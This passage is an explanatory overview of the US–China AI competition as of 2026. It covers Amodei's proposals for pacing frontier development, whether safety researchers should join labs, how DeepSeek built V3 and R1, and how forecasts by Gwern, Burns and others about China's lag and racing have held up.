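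Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again rejected a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted to keep export controls, and welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

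This answers "then what?", but the American lead may be too short for it to work. Bauschard reports that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American lead in research at a few months, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought safety would take many years and would therefore probably require a deal with China. He estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though his model gives a wide range.

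Parrack was more hopeful because he thought America's real advantage was compute, of which it had about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab had perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety, and later match Chinese progress with only part of its chips. These are rough estimates, and he warned that the lead would be worthless if China could steal the models overnight.

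Racing to get a lead in order to use it for safety might be justified if going faster now gave labs extra time later, when the models were more worth studying. But if Chinese labs copy each American advance within months, going faster brings the dangerous period closer without adding much to the lead. Export controls and better security can lengthen the lead without making American labs go faster, so they suit Amodei's purpose much better. Someone also has to choose to slow down when the time comes, and Amodei can decide that for Anthropic but not for its competitors or the president.

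### Should a safety-minded person join a lab?

"My work keeps the West ahead" is even weaker as a reason to take a job, because one person has so little effect on the lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 researchers and one more makes it 0.1% faster. After a year, the lab would be about nine hours ahead of where it would have been. A researcher ten times as productive would put it less than four days ahead. The true effect is smaller, because the lab would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good and Chinese labs will copy some of the results.

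This doesn't show that joining is wrong, because one researcher adds just as little to the danger, and in the worked example only the ratio between the two effects matters. But a benefit of a few hours is easily outweighed by whatever else the person could do in that job or another.

Gwern's argument doesn't affect several of those other reasons. A researcher might want to study how to control advanced models, which may require access that only a lab can give. Someone else might hope to change how the company behaves. Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that works, it would work even if China had no AI labs.

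Amodei admits that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence while setting a safety standard that he considers far too low. A candidate who rejects the race with China can therefore end up helping Anthropic race OpenAI and Google. How much they add to the pace depends a good deal on the work they do. Making models more powerful adds to it directly, while research on controlling them may add less, though it can also make them easier to sell.

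People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether to stay at a lab. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best.

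## What did DeepSeek and later Chinese models change?

In November 2024 Gwern described Chinese labs as "chasing Western taillights". Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good at mathematics and programming as the best model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a general language model from December, and let anyone download both. Critics soon cited the two models as proof that Gwern and others had underestimated China.

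### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a mixture of experts, a network that contains many smaller ones and a router that picks the few best suited to each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's slowed-down H800 chips. To keep the chips from idling, DeepSeek wrote software that passes one set of results between them while they calculate another.

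The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covers only the final training run, not earlier research and trial runs. Because the rent is assumed, the figure is also a poor guide to what the company spent on chips and staff. The chip-hour count is believable, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million, which suggests good engineering rather than a mysterious shortcut.

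R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek worked out its own and explained it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right and the layout correct, and nobody marked the reasoning. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards for the whole group:

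advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, ignoring layout, the right answers get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer solutions and check its own work, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of either at this stage.

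This first version, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on about 800,000 more. DeepSeek said R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, a figure that again excludes preparatory experiments.

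| Test | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming but did noticeably worse on factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to use from mainland China.

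### Had DeepSeek only copied?

Gwern had written that Chinese research was going into polishing existing models and "borrowing or cheating on others' model capabilities". That was already unfair to DeepSeek. Earlier in 2024 the company had published its design for the experts, the method of comparing answers in groups that it later used for R1, and a compressed form of attention that lets a model keep much less in memory while it reads a long text. V3 also had a new way to spread work evenly among the experts. After each training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the routing score of any expert with too much work and raised the score of any with too little.

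Gwern was also wrong to think that China's scattered chip supply was good only for small models or for running finished ones. DeepSeek trained V3, a large model, on 2,048 chips, which is not far from the batches of "a thousand there" that Gwern had dismissed.

But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, so DeepSeek knew the goal was reachable. It also had some indirect help from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by those models, though it said it had not added them on purpose. Nobody outside the company can tell how much those answers contributed. DeepSeek seems to have been a fast follower that also did original research, which Gwern's account of timid copying did not really allow for.

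### Gwern's three checks

Gwern ended the November 2024 comment with questions for readers to ask themselves after 6, 12 and 18 months.

Gwern had suggested that in May 2025 readers ask whether they were reading research papers in Mandarin or English, and where the result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from. The papers were in English, including DeepSeek's, but the result was arguably DeepSeek's R1, which probably counts against Gwern's argument. OpenAI had achieved a similar result first, but it kept its method secret, so other researchers could not copy it. DeepSeek published both its method and its model. *Assembly of Experts* (June 2025), for example, makes new models by combining parts of DeepSeek's.

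In November 2025, the best AI data centre in the world was clearly not in mainland China. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that month that the American boom in data centres had "no Chinese equivalent". Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both estimates are speculative, but they would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion.

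Gwern asked whether, in May 2026, readers were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one. They mostly weren't. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's new V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that developers could not easily have trained on, the scores were 46% and 79%. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese assessment that relies mainly on users' experience, similarly concluded that Chinese models had nearly caught up on short tasks and on anything in Chinese, but still lost track during long programming jobs. It estimated that closing that gap would take another one or two years.

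Gwern's test was easy to pass, because a Chinese model that equalled the best American one would still have counted in Gwern's favour. Within weeks, it also became less clear whether Gwern had passed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that in June a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job by itself. In July the technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched to Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, for much of his daily work. In AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), he said that it "just seems snappier", which praises its convenience more than its ability.

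### Burns's forecasts

In June 2024 Burns gave a 60% chance that a Chinese model would top the LMSYS leaderboard by the end of the year. It ranks models by votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. No Chinese model did so by the deadline, but less than a month later, on 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. In mid-2026, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* still treated it as an open question whether a Chinese lab would take first place on a major leaderboard and hold it.

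Burns did better on video. He gave an 80% chance that the Chinese public would have a video generator better than Sora by the end of 2024, and said Kling's public release would settle it. Kuaishou released Kling that summer, though whether it was better than Sora is partly subjective. The 70% chance he gave for videos several minutes long looks too high, since Huxiu still listed long professional videos as a Chinese weakness two years later.

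Burns also gave even odds that a Chinese company would make chips as good as those of TSMC or Samsung by June 2026. That forecast almost certainly failed, since seven months before the deadline Alexander described China as "very far behind" and expecting to need ten years. Burns gave 70% odds that cheap Chinese robots would crush Western makers, but he set no date, even when a reader asked for one. He gave 60% odds that Nvidia would suddenly collapse, but withdrew that forecast when another reader pointed out that he had misunderstood the paper it was based on. On the whole, he correctly predicted that Chinese labs would copy quickly but expected them to lead too soon.

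### How large was the lag in 2026?

Most estimates of China's lag are between four and eight months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. From 2023 to December 2025, every frontier model on that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 had passed its score by July 2025.

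In May 2026, CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind the leading American models. Its method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task that best explain which models solved which tasks. On this scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI is an American agency and might like to find an American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's.

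Later estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. In September, Mozilla reported the same lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought K3 could cut the gap to "weeks". But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British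 and American government testers, found K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

The gap looks smaller still in percentages. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Bloomberg's analysts put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are hard to interpret, because all good models score nearly the same on an easy test. V4 scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's three mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored only slightly higher, but the two were more than 30 points apart on the private programming test.

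The compute gap seems to have barely changed, from ten to one in Alexander's estimate of late 2025 to about nine to one in Parrack's a year later.

### Does a steady lag support Gwern?

Gwern predicted that Chinese AI would "somehow" always be "just 6 months behind", because by the time it caught up with any achievement, the leaders would have moved on. He meant the phrase to mock people who kept announcing that China was about to overtake, but six months turned out to be a good forecast of the gap. A lab that copies each American model half a year later will look impressive at every release, and someone who sees only the releases may conclude each time that it has caught up.

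A lag in months can also shrink without the gap in ability shrinking. Since the first reasoning models, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag amounted to about eight points. The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 also amounted to eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models are a fair stand-in for Chinese ones, China was fewer months behind but about as far behind in ability, because everyone's models were improving faster.

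Gwern's forecast has done worse on whether the lag would grow. Gwern thought catching up might get harder with each increase in scale, which should have widened the lag. It hasn't widened so far, although Gwern was looking four years ahead, to 2028.

Critics of Gwern reply that China is too close to ignore at four to eight months behind. A single mistake, theft or delay could erase the American lead, and a country does not need the best model to gain from AI. V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, and Huxiu put Chinese models at about 41% of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. DW (2026) said China had narrowed the gap from as much as five years to a few months. This is a good objection to treating Chinese AI as irrelevant, which Gwern's tone sometimes encouraged, but a weaker one to the claim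 that China was following, since a follower can be close behind and commercially successful.

### Was China racing by then?

Whether anyone in China was racing depends on aims and spending, which the lag behind American models does not measure. The word "racing" is also ambiguous. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as still "racing" to build more powerful models, but that word could describe any two competitors with good products.

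DeepSeek is the best candidate for a Chinese company racing to build AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes in AGI, and the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" begins by describing language models as steadily narrowing the gap to it. So at least one leading Chinese company was trying to reach AGI, and Gwern was wrong if he meant that nobody in China cared about it. But DeepSeek did not have the resources to outspend its American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much computing to train as DeepSeek's R1.

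Chinese leaders became more interested in AI after R1. They held high-level meetings with technology companies and promised new investment, and some local governments announced policies on AGI. But national policy was mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Xi Jinping had spoken of mobilising the country as it once did to build nuclear weapons and a satellite, but in 2025 he had not directed any such effort at AGI. Private American investment in AI came to $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's 2026 report, and the leading Chinese labs had far less to spend.

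Alexander thought Beijing had chosen to accept models one or two years behind America's while it built up its chip industry, and hoped to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner. He argued that leaders who expected superintelligence would not be so relaxed about getting there second. That is a reasonable inference about the leadership in 2025, although leaders can also appear relaxed in public because they have no better option.

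In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the draft simplifies licences for open-source exports. The controls show that Beijing considers the technology valuable, but they are weak evidence of a race to AGI, because a government trying to win one would be unlikely to make it easier for its companies to give away their best models.

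Lovely's proposed sign of a state race was compute concentrated in government projects. He illustrated it with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which China builds a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station and gives one joint project almost half of the country's AI compute. Nothing like this was publicly known by the end of 2026. If anything, Chinese AI had become less concentrated. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in late 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models close to the best in the country. A secret project remains possible, but it would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide for long.

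### The 2025 dispute over who had been wrong

The LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* accused Gwern, Lovely and others of making confident predictions about China and then failing to admit their mistakes. Its author thought Chinese companies had "obviously caught up" and that it therefore no longer mattered whether anyone called this a race.

Lovely replied that DeepSeek did not clearly refute Gwern. He considered V3 and R1 impressive but no more capable than the best American models, though he thought they might have set a record for ability at a given cost. He accepted that another part of Gwern's comment had held up less well. He still saw no proof that China as a country was racing, but thought that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI and had "changed the landscape a lot".

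The post also quoted Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, as saying on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy answered that this had been true at the time, when only American companies were stoking the race, and that others had joined two years later. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and is told in 2008 that he was wrong. The comparison fails because he had made a claim about risk, which concerns what may happen later. Someone who said in 2006 that there was no appreciable risk of a recession would have been badly wrong. Leahy is more convincing when he says that American talk of a race helped start one, which he had warned against.

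The post's author asked in the same thread what it would take for Gwern to admit being wrong. Gwern does not seem to have answered, and had not amended the original comment by June 2026. The comment still groups DeepSeek with Meta's Llama as cheap and useful models with "nothing there to really stir the animal spirits".
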